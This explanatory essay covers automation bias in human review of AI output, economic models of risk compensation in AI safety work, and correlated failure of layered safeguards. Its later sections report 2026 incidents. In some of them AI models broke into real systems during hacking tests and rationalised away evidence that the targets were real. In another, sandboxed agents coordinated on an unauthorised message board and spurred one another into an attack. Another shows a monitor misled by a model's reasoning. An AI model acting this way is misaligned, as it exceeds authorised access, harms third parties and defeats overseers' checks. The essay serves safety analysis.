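Readers can be right to trust a headline a little more because fact-checkers have not labelled it false. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label half of the false ones. Of the 75 left unlabelled, 25 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is false falls from a half to a third. But a reader who believes that fact-checkers catch 90 per cent of false headlines will put that chance at about 9 per cent and trust the headline too much.

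Labels on AI-generated content can lead to the same mistake. A fraudster can choose a generator that adds no label, so the absence of one is least informative for the most harmful content.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they marked some true headlines as verified, the extra trust in unlabelled false ones disappeared, presumably because readers could see that "unlabelled" meant "unchecked". However, verifying everything people see online would take an enormous effort.

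Medical software that highlights suspicious areas on a scan can similarly give readers false reassurance about the rest of it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 per cent with the AI, compared with 71 per cent without it. The software misled these readers without displaying any false statement. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the fall is large.

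### When the tool improves the checker

The strongest evidence that AI can improve human checking comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme (full results in Gommers and colleagues, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent when two radiologists read each scan without it. False alarms were no more common. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, largely because it sorted scans by risk and most then needed only one reader.

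Faster reading did not lead to appreciably more cancers being missed and then found before the next screening. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for these radiologists already include the effect of any automation bias, and the benefits outweighed it. The Chinese knee study shows how this can happen. With the AI's help, clinicians' accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on scans the AI got right and fell by about 10 points on scans it got wrong. Because the AI was right ten times as often as it was wrong, relying on it improved accuracy overall.

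This depends on the tool staying accurate, and the person using it may not be able to tell whether it has. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later test in which it missed two-thirds of cases. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out what share of cases the system misses. The Swedish trial didn't measure how well its radiologists would read scans if the AI were unavailable, so it doesn't show whether they lost any skill.

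AI has been less useful for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial of 50 physicians, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily people can check the output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. This explanation fits the evidence from both kinds of task, but no trial has tested it directly, and newer models may be easier to work with. If Sánchez is right, a control may be more likely to strengthen human judgement by directing people's attention than by giving them a conclusion.

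### Do the remedies work?

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* finds that reviews of the field mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. But researchers have tested some of these remedies, with mixed results.

The most promising way to help people spot rare targets is to plant known ones among the real items. Airports already do this, mainly to train and monitor staff, by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of 250 displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and gave feedback after each one. The added displays either all contained a T or were a mix of displays with and without one. There was no clear rise in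 false alarms.

Further experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common. This may explain why feedback worsens the rarity effect in some studies but is used alongside a successful remedy in others, because people learn from feedback on real items that targets are rare, while feedback on planted ones leads them to expect more.

However, the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter helped them much less in finding the other. An employer who tests staff with last year's fake emails may therefore keep them alert to old scams rather than current ones.

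Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried a similar method on a working platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled blood cells were cancerous. When half of the practice images mixed in with them were cancerous, rather than a fifth, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells. Fewer misses usually come with more false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes of an earlier version of the method.

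In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than the traditional alternative of having two people screen each image. But adding readers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues analysed an experiment in which only a tenth of the cells were cancerous and the average student missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because the vote misses a cell whenever most of the students do.

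Another approach is to change when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when it appeared immediately with an explanation. Participants also disliked the designs that worked best, so a company that lets customers choose may not keep those designs for long.

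A system could also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The Peking University researchers estimate that hiding the AI's diagnosis in its least reliable range would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They calculated this from the same clinicians' earlier answers and did not test it in practice. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also a simulation, finds that withholding advice helps when the person is a better judge than the AI, but does harm when the AI is better.

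Explanations and clearer displays have improved human checking less than hoped. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a study in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased AI predictions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display for people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Their added confidence could lead them to check less next time.

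People with general training can still be misled by bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

The obvious remedy for lost skill is regular practice without the tool. The Norwegian doctors' steady results after the AI was gone are encouraging, but Pedersen and colleagues did not compare different amounts of practice. Learning with AI may not be harmful in itself. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with an AI tool later did better on measures of quality, though the study included only six doctors.

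Practising without the tool on real patients also means missing some adenomas. If the tool raises the detection rate by 14.4 percentage points, a hospital that switches it off for one colonoscopy in ten will miss adenomas in about 14 more of every 1,000 patients. Doctors could practise spotting adenomas on recorded examinations without this risk to patients, but they could not practise handling the camera that way.

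## Does safety work lead developers to deploy more dangerous systems?

Safeguards can change which models AI developers choose to release. A company may hold back a powerful model because criminals could easily misuse it, then release the model once it has a good filter. If some misuse still gets past the filter, the public may be in more danger than when the company had no filter and kept the model back.

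### One developer

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reduces the problem to a single developer. People outside the company first do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which combines the capability of its system and the scale of the release. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

so releasing nothing is perfectly safe, more capability is more dangerous, and safety work reduces the danger of any given system. The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

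P × (C + k)

Adding a little capability raises C + k by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers P by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The developer stops adding capability when these proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or releases nothing if S is less than k. Substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives P = e^(−1 + k/S). The table uses k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same, if C cannot exceed 3 |
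|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

If k is positive, meaning that the developer considers life without AI better than the catastrophe, then with little safety work even a weak system is too dangerous to be worth releasing, and nobody comes to harm. More safety work makes a release worthwhile, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards 37 per cent. If k is zero, that chance is 37 per cent however much safety work people do. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

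Trammell explains this result by treating safety work as a discount on capability, since doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes may spend some of the savings on potatoes, or she may switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes. Capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. When k is zero, the two effects cancel out. When k is positive, the developer would still have something to enjoy without any capability. This makes capability and survival closer substitutes, so the developer gives up some survival for more capability.

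Safety improvements had a similar effect in aviation. Early improvements made crashes more common because they made flying common. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements reduced the danger, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly. Trammell writes that passengers on riskier flights might get a slightly cheaper ticket and skip the safety video.

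The last column of the table adds a similar limit by capping capability at 3. Once the developer reaches that cap, it can't respond to more safety work by releasing a stronger system, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises again. The relationship is U-shaped, and S has to reach 6 before the world is as safe as it was at S = 2.

### Which assumptions matter?

The price argument works for any formula in which doubling safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. Trammell also notes that safety work can't make a harmless system safer, so on average it must help more at higher levels of capability. But individual projects can differ. For example, a better filter for a chatbot that a company was going to release anyway reduces harm without making a much more dangerous product worth selling.

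A more doubtful assumption is that fear of catastrophe holds the developer back. One reader of the post objected that companies were already developing AI about as fast as they could. If so, safety work could not lead them to go faster. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, but expected restraint to become more common as systems grew more dangerous. That has begun to happen. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of OpenAI's work. A developer that slows down because its safeguards are inadequate can speed up again when they improve.

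The developer in the model also knows exactly how effective the safety work has been. Suppose S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4. It then releases a system with a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 per cent to 22 per cent. In the comments on *Notes on risk compensation*, a reader argues that AI companies and outside safety researchers differ more in their beliefs about the danger than in what they want. If so, tests that reveal how dangerous a system is could be especially valuable, because they make companies more cautious, while other safety work might make them bolder.

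Accepting less safety is rational for the developer. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 4, because it thinks the extra capability is worth the risk. But other people share the risk and may not share the gain. Someone who values life without AI as much as the developer does, but benefits only a quarter as much from capability, would see her expected payoff fall from 1 to 0.83.

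### When the developer cuts its own safety work

Outside safety work can also fail to help because the developer responds by doing less of its own. If a charity pays for two of the four safety projects that a company had planned, the company may fund only the other two, which leaves its product no safer than it would have been without the charity. This crowding out can happen even if the company never releases anything more capable. Trammell leaves it out of the model by assuming that the developer does no safety work itself.

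Evidence of crowding out would appear in a company's safety budget, while evidence of risk compensation would appear in what it releases. A charity can reduce crowding out by paying for work the company would never have done, but that work could still lead to risk compensation if it makes a more dangerous model look fit for release.

Both responses take time. If outsiders add a safeguard after the developer has settled its plans, the safeguard makes the system safer until the developer can change those plans. Safety work is therefore likely to look more effective in its first few months than it turns out to be over several years.

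### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety improvement for performance, because a slightly more capable system may win customers from a rival. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which firms choose between safety and performance. When a breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, firms in the model respond by choosing higher performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this response can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

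In a simple invented example, two firms compete for a fixed prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and the chance of avoiding it is e^(−C/S) as before, where C is now the combined capability. If the firms are level, each small unit of capability a firm adds raises its chance of winning by a proportion of 1/C and lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a proportion of 1/S. Each firm stops adding capability when these proportions are equal, which happens when C equals S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 37 per cent, however much safety work anyone does. Adding a third firm lowers it to 14 per cent. The firms could all be safer, with the same chances of winning, if they agreed to cut their capability equally.

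Firms stop offsetting safety gains when they can't easily improve performance any further. If neither firm can exceed a capability of 3, raising S from 4 to 6 achieves nothing, but raising it to 10 lifts the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 55 per cent. In the model by Trager and colleagues, too, small safety improvements may do nothing while a large one helps. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies don't care about safety, because those companies are already building the most powerful systems they can.

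Safety work can even increase total risk in that model, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This result requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the competition. Trammell expects developers to more than offset a safety improvement when they prefer life without AI to a catastrophe and safety fears keep them far below the capability they would otherwise choose. But Trammell thinks the offset is usually partial, because these conditions often fail and people respond slowly.

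*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Firms use it for both safety and performance, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that a firm quadruples the amount it uses for each. The extra computing power for safety would double the firm's odds of avoiding disaster if performance stayed the same. But performance also doubles, and if that cuts the odds to a quarter, they end up half as good as before. If it cuts them by only a third, the firm becomes safer. A government that subsidises computing power in the hope that firms will use some of it for safety is relying on the second case.

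Subsidizing the most careful firm doesn't reliably reduce the risk either. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy to a firm only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes disaster more likely, partly because a closer race tempts every firm to neglect safety. A very large subsidy to one firm does reduce the risk, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But this would create a near-monopoly, which has drawbacks that the model leaves out.

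### Does the kind of safety work matter?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result about one kind of safety work. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. They can race or stay level with the research.

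In the simplest version of the model, the danger does not depend on how far the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. If the danger, measured as a rate of disaster, is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, only pacing (advancing no faster than safety research) is stable. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

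Suppose the danger is 0.8 and the firms are pacing themselves. Safety work that halves the danger of getting ahead, to 0.4, makes them start racing, so they face a constant risk where before they faced none. Safety work that raises the speed at which they can safely advance, from half their top speed to 70 per cent of it, lowers the two thresholds to 0.3 and 0.6. A danger of 0.8 is then high enough to rule out racing, because a firm that can safely advance that fast has little to gain from going faster.

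A better way to contain a misbehaving model makes an accident less harmful, and the same discovery may also let researchers study stronger models safely. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable models until release, because a firm could build a lead before its rival noticed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of how much safety work and slowing down would each reduce the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three racing labs have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure from another group's scenario that isn't a forecast. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall to about 54 per cent. A common limit on how much they put into making models more capable would lower it to about 4 per cent. Safety work reduces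 the risk in this model, but it doesn't remove the labs' reason to race.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more often. If companies behave the same way, a firm that is losing may take risks whether or not its safeguards have improved. But the participants were playing a game, and a company has lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect, which may make it more cautious.

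### Do companies weigh safety this neatly?

These models all assume that developers balance safety against capability in a consistent way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes cases in which this is roughly true and others in which it isn't. For example, employees who threaten to resign might persuade a company to give up a certain amount for safety and let them choose the measures. Measures that required less sacrifice would then increase safety, because the employees could achieve more within the agreed limit.

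Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of AI agents adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If an invention reduced this to 5 per cent, a company with a fixed safety budget would spend the savings on more safeguards, whereas the developer in Trammell's model would be more likely to spend them on capability.

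Redwood Research also warns that a company under pressure from regulators or the public may choose whatever measure satisfies them, even if it does little for safety. Such a measure could do harm if it persuades people that a dangerous model is ready for release.

### Policies that make release depend on safeguards

Trammell gives a possible example of risk compensation by AI companies. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. Nobody has measured whether it did, but companies have since written their own rules linking model releases to safeguards.

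OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also sufficiently minimize them during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

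OpenAI applied these rules to its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards, and it released the model two days later, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

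One important safeguard had become weaker. Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI had announced in August that it was expanding this monitoring. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety report on Astra described a substantial decline in how well the monitoring works. Other safeguards may have made up for this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in the weeks before the release, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether Astra met a standard the company had set in advance.

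The Astra decision shows that safeguards can allow the release of a more dangerous model, but it does not show that they increased the overall danger. Whether they did depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. The safeguards exposed the public to a new risk if OpenAI would otherwise have kept Astra in the laboratory, but they reduced the risk if competition would have led it to release Astra anyway. OpenAI's framework suggests that it would have kept Astra in the laboratory, but the company could have changed that framework.

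Anthropic has already changed its rules in this way. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model that passed a danger threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that no others were needed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. A new version of the policy replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, along with reports that estimate the risk from all its released models, and says it can still pause when it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026).

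### When is a release justified?

A natural reply is that safeguards exist so that people can use powerful systems. People accept that brakes let trains run faster, and a model that finds security flaws can help the people who repair them. A company that kept improving its safeguards but never released a more capable model would be wasting those improvements.

Releasing a more capable model doesn't prove that a developer has over-compensated for better safeguards. But better safeguards don't necessarily justify the release, because the danger may have grown faster than the safeguards improved. Suppose an old model would enable 100 successful cyberattacks a year without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 80 per cent of them, leaving 20. A new model would enable 1,000, and its safeguards stop 95 per cent, leaving 50. The new safeguards let through a much smaller share of attacks, but the number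 of successful attacks still more than doubles. The safeguards would have to stop 98 per cent to keep the number at 20.

Releasing a model that criminals use in attacks might still be acceptable if defenders use it to prevent more harm than it enables. The release should therefore be judged by the harm the model enables minus the harm it prevents, compared with what would have happened without the release. Investigators could estimate part of this by tracing attacks to the models that criminals used, though criminals might have carried out some of those attacks with a rival developer's model instead.

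Before a release, a company could publish how much misuse it expects its safeguards to stop and how much harm it is prepared to accept. Independent testers could later compare this forecast with what happened, which would make the company's decision easier to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) moves in this direction by calling for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before certain training continues. It describes a full argument of this kind as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

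A company's response when a safeguard proves weaker than expected would be even more informative. If safeguards really justify its releases, the company should then restrict the model. If it expands access when safeguards seem strong but leaves access unchanged when they turn out to be weak, it is over-compensating, regardless of its stated policy.

### A limit on the response

Trammell suggests concentrating on safety work for systems that companies would release anyway, or supporting policies that cap capability. In *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), Guest and colleagues call risk compensation by AI developers the "dangerous valley problem". One of their remedies is a licensing system that would let regulators block any release riskier than society was willing to accept.

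In the one-developer model, safety work and a legal limit on capability are complements. Without a limit, raising S from 4 to 10 lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47 to 41 per cent. If the law limits capability to 3, the same increase in S raises that chance from 47 to 74 per cent. The limit also becomes more useful as safety work improves, since at S = 4 the developer would not have exceeded it anyway. But at S = 10 the limit reduces the developer's expected payoff from 4.07 to 2.96, and anyone who would have benefited from a more capable system loses some of that benefit.

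## Why do layers of protection fail together?

Organisations rarely rely on a single safeguard against a serious danger. Engineers call using several layers of protection against the same harm *defence in depth*. The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up, which becomes less likely when another slice is added.

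Extra layers make an attack less likely to get through, but how much less depends on whether the layers fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. If two layers fail independently and each misses 10 per cent of attacks, together they miss only 1 per cent.

### A shared cause

Suppose instead that something disables both layers 5 per cent of the time, as a power cut might stop both an alarm and a camera. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, so during the other 95 per cent of the time it must miss about 5.3 per cent, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. If the layers are independent during that time, the share of attacks that gets past both is

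0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent layers. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, since each misses 10 per cent either way.

| Number of layers | Attacks missed, if layers are independent | Attacks missed, if a shared cause disables all of them 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

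When layers share a cause of failure, adding a third layer of the same kind prevents almost no further misses. Halving the time that cause operates would by itself cut a two-layer system's miss rate from 5.3 to about 2.8 per cent.

Layers can also fail together when none has broken down, because some attacks are harder for every layer to stop. Suppose two layers each miss 1 per cent of easy attacks and 19 per cent of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks on average, but both miss 1.8 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that multiplying the averages would give. If attackers learn to use only the hard kind, both miss 3.6 per cent. The Swiss cheese model therefore suits accidents better than attacks, since attackers look for places where the holes line up.

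### More guards, less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure, and gave three reasons.

One reason layers fail together is that an added layer can introduce a new common cause of failure. A guard knows the site and may carry a weapon, so a disloyal guard can defeat defences that would stop an outsider. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief's accomplice, going from 10 guards to 20 raises the chance of having at least one accomplice from about 1 to about 2 per cent. If one accomplice is enough for a theft, the extra guards are worthwhile only if they reduce the risk from outsiders by more than one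 percentage point.

Guards may also shirk because they know that others are on watch, like the two reviewers in the earlier example who each relied on the other. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) takes Sagan's central insight to be that guards affect one another's performance, whereas spare machine parts are assumed not to. Bunn adds that the problem arises almost anywhere managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

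Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, which is risk compensation by an organisation. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 fits this description. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the first ring after earlier flights, but NASA kept flying, partly because the second ring was a backup. Both rings failed in one joint on an unusually cold morning, and seven people died. The cold was also a common cause, because it stiffened both rings.

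Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave as Sagan hypothesised. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended analysing the risks of terrorism instead. The two approaches are compatible because a good analysis of a site's risks would include disloyal and inattentive guards. Sagan's argument gives a reason to check for these effects before adding a layer, but it does not establish that they usually outweigh the benefit.

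### The tests that reached the internet

In 2026 two AI companies discovered that models had broken into real computer systems during safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure its hacking ability by asking it to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that they can see what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

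Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, in each of which a different Claude model gained access to other organisations' systems during testing. An outside partner had built the test environments, and the instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. The earliest incident happened in January. Anthropic found the first three only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything either.

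In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment. The other layers were weak. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked every route to the internet beforehand, and the instructions set no limits on where the model could search. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

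The only remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had reason to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September it had changed its view. Claude Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that it was on the real internet but kept explaining it away. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, it generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. A third stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though it continued in most reruns.

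Anthropic's false belief that the environments were sealed weakened several layers at once. The company considered it safe to run the models without their usual safeguards, and it told them they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as imitations. But the false belief can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because Anthropic reports that the model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, where the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

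### Agents that were supposed to be alone

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

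Here, too, OpenAI trusted the isolation of the test environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's released products and without the software it uses to monitor models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

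Employees had seen warning signs. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call staff responding to an alert on 27 June traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the company found and repaired a serious compromise, then resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The managers in charge of the response had not understood what the message board meant.

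The internal service that OpenAI had given the agents for installing software resembles the added components Sagan warned about. It was meant partly to keep the agents from having to contact public sites directly, but it became their main way out and their meeting place. Because many agents shared the service, all of them could use a weakness that one found.

The agents did not restrain themselves independently of one another either. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because attacking a real company would be unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But 1,200 agents that can persuade one another provide much less protection than 1,200 agents judging independently would.

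### When the monitor reads the same argument

Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents, and found an unusually clear case of correlated failure. One monitor, itself built on a Claude model, reads records of what other models did and wrote. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

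The same bad argument had therefore defeated both the model's restraint and the check on it. But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a good solution. The same monitor would have caught the model that eventually stopped, but probably only because that model wrote that it had caused harm. A monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't would be less likely to both miss the same incident than two that read it.

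Anthropic has since built monitors that block escape attempts as they happen, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This suggests the monitors would catch a repeat, but it is less reassuring about new kinds of failure, because Anthropic knew what to look for when it designed them.

### Did trust in isolation weaken the other checks?

The companies' accounts show that isolation failed while other layers were missing or weak. Confidence in isolation may have made people neglect the other layers, which would be an example of Sagan's overcompensation, and some of the evidence supports this explanation. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as training its strongest models and using them inside the company, and had not extended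 that monitoring to every test.

But there are other explanations. Both companies would have switched off some safeguards in any test of hacking ability, however much they trusted the isolation. Monitoring also takes staff and computing power, and Anthropic's teams had been struggling since the spring to check training environments as fast as colleagues produced them. A company short of both could have neglected its tests without feeling especially confident about them.

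Internal records might settle the question if they showed that managers turned down extra monitoring because the environment was sealed. Evidence that the companies monitored well-isolated tests less than poorly isolated ones of similar danger would also suggest that isolation had displaced monitoring. Neither kind of evidence is public. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, but their remit excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Most of what is known about the missing safeguards therefore comes from the companies.

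Accident reports also make layers seem to fail together more often than they do. If isolation fails and a monitor stops the model a minute later, there may be no incident to report. People who read only about disasters will see cases where every layer failed, even if the layers are independent.

Even independent layers would sometimes fail together, given enough attempts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs. If isolation failed in 1 per cent of that many runs and an independent monitor missed 1 per cent of those failures, about 14 runs would get past both.

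### What the companies changed

Both companies stopped relying on isolation alone. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and resumed them with software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to first have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should now tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because the instruction still makes sense if the isolation fails.

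OpenAI strengthened its isolation so that a single breach should not open a path to the internet. It also made monitoring compulsory whenever models above a certain capability use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends defence in depth from research to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that training now takes place offline, that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

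These layers are more varied than the ones they replaced, but they may still share a weakness. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If the model that tests the sandbox, the model that monitors it and the model inside it were trained in similar ways, they could all miss the same flaw.

### When are different kinds of layer more independent?

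Layers tend to fail together when they depend on the same information, equipment, people or incentives. Technical, legal and human safeguards often have less in common than three of the same kind, which is the best reason for combining them. In the worked example, adding a third layer with the same weakness as the first two cut the misses from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent. Adding a much worse layer without that weakness, one that missed half of all attacks, would cut them to 2.6 per cent instead.

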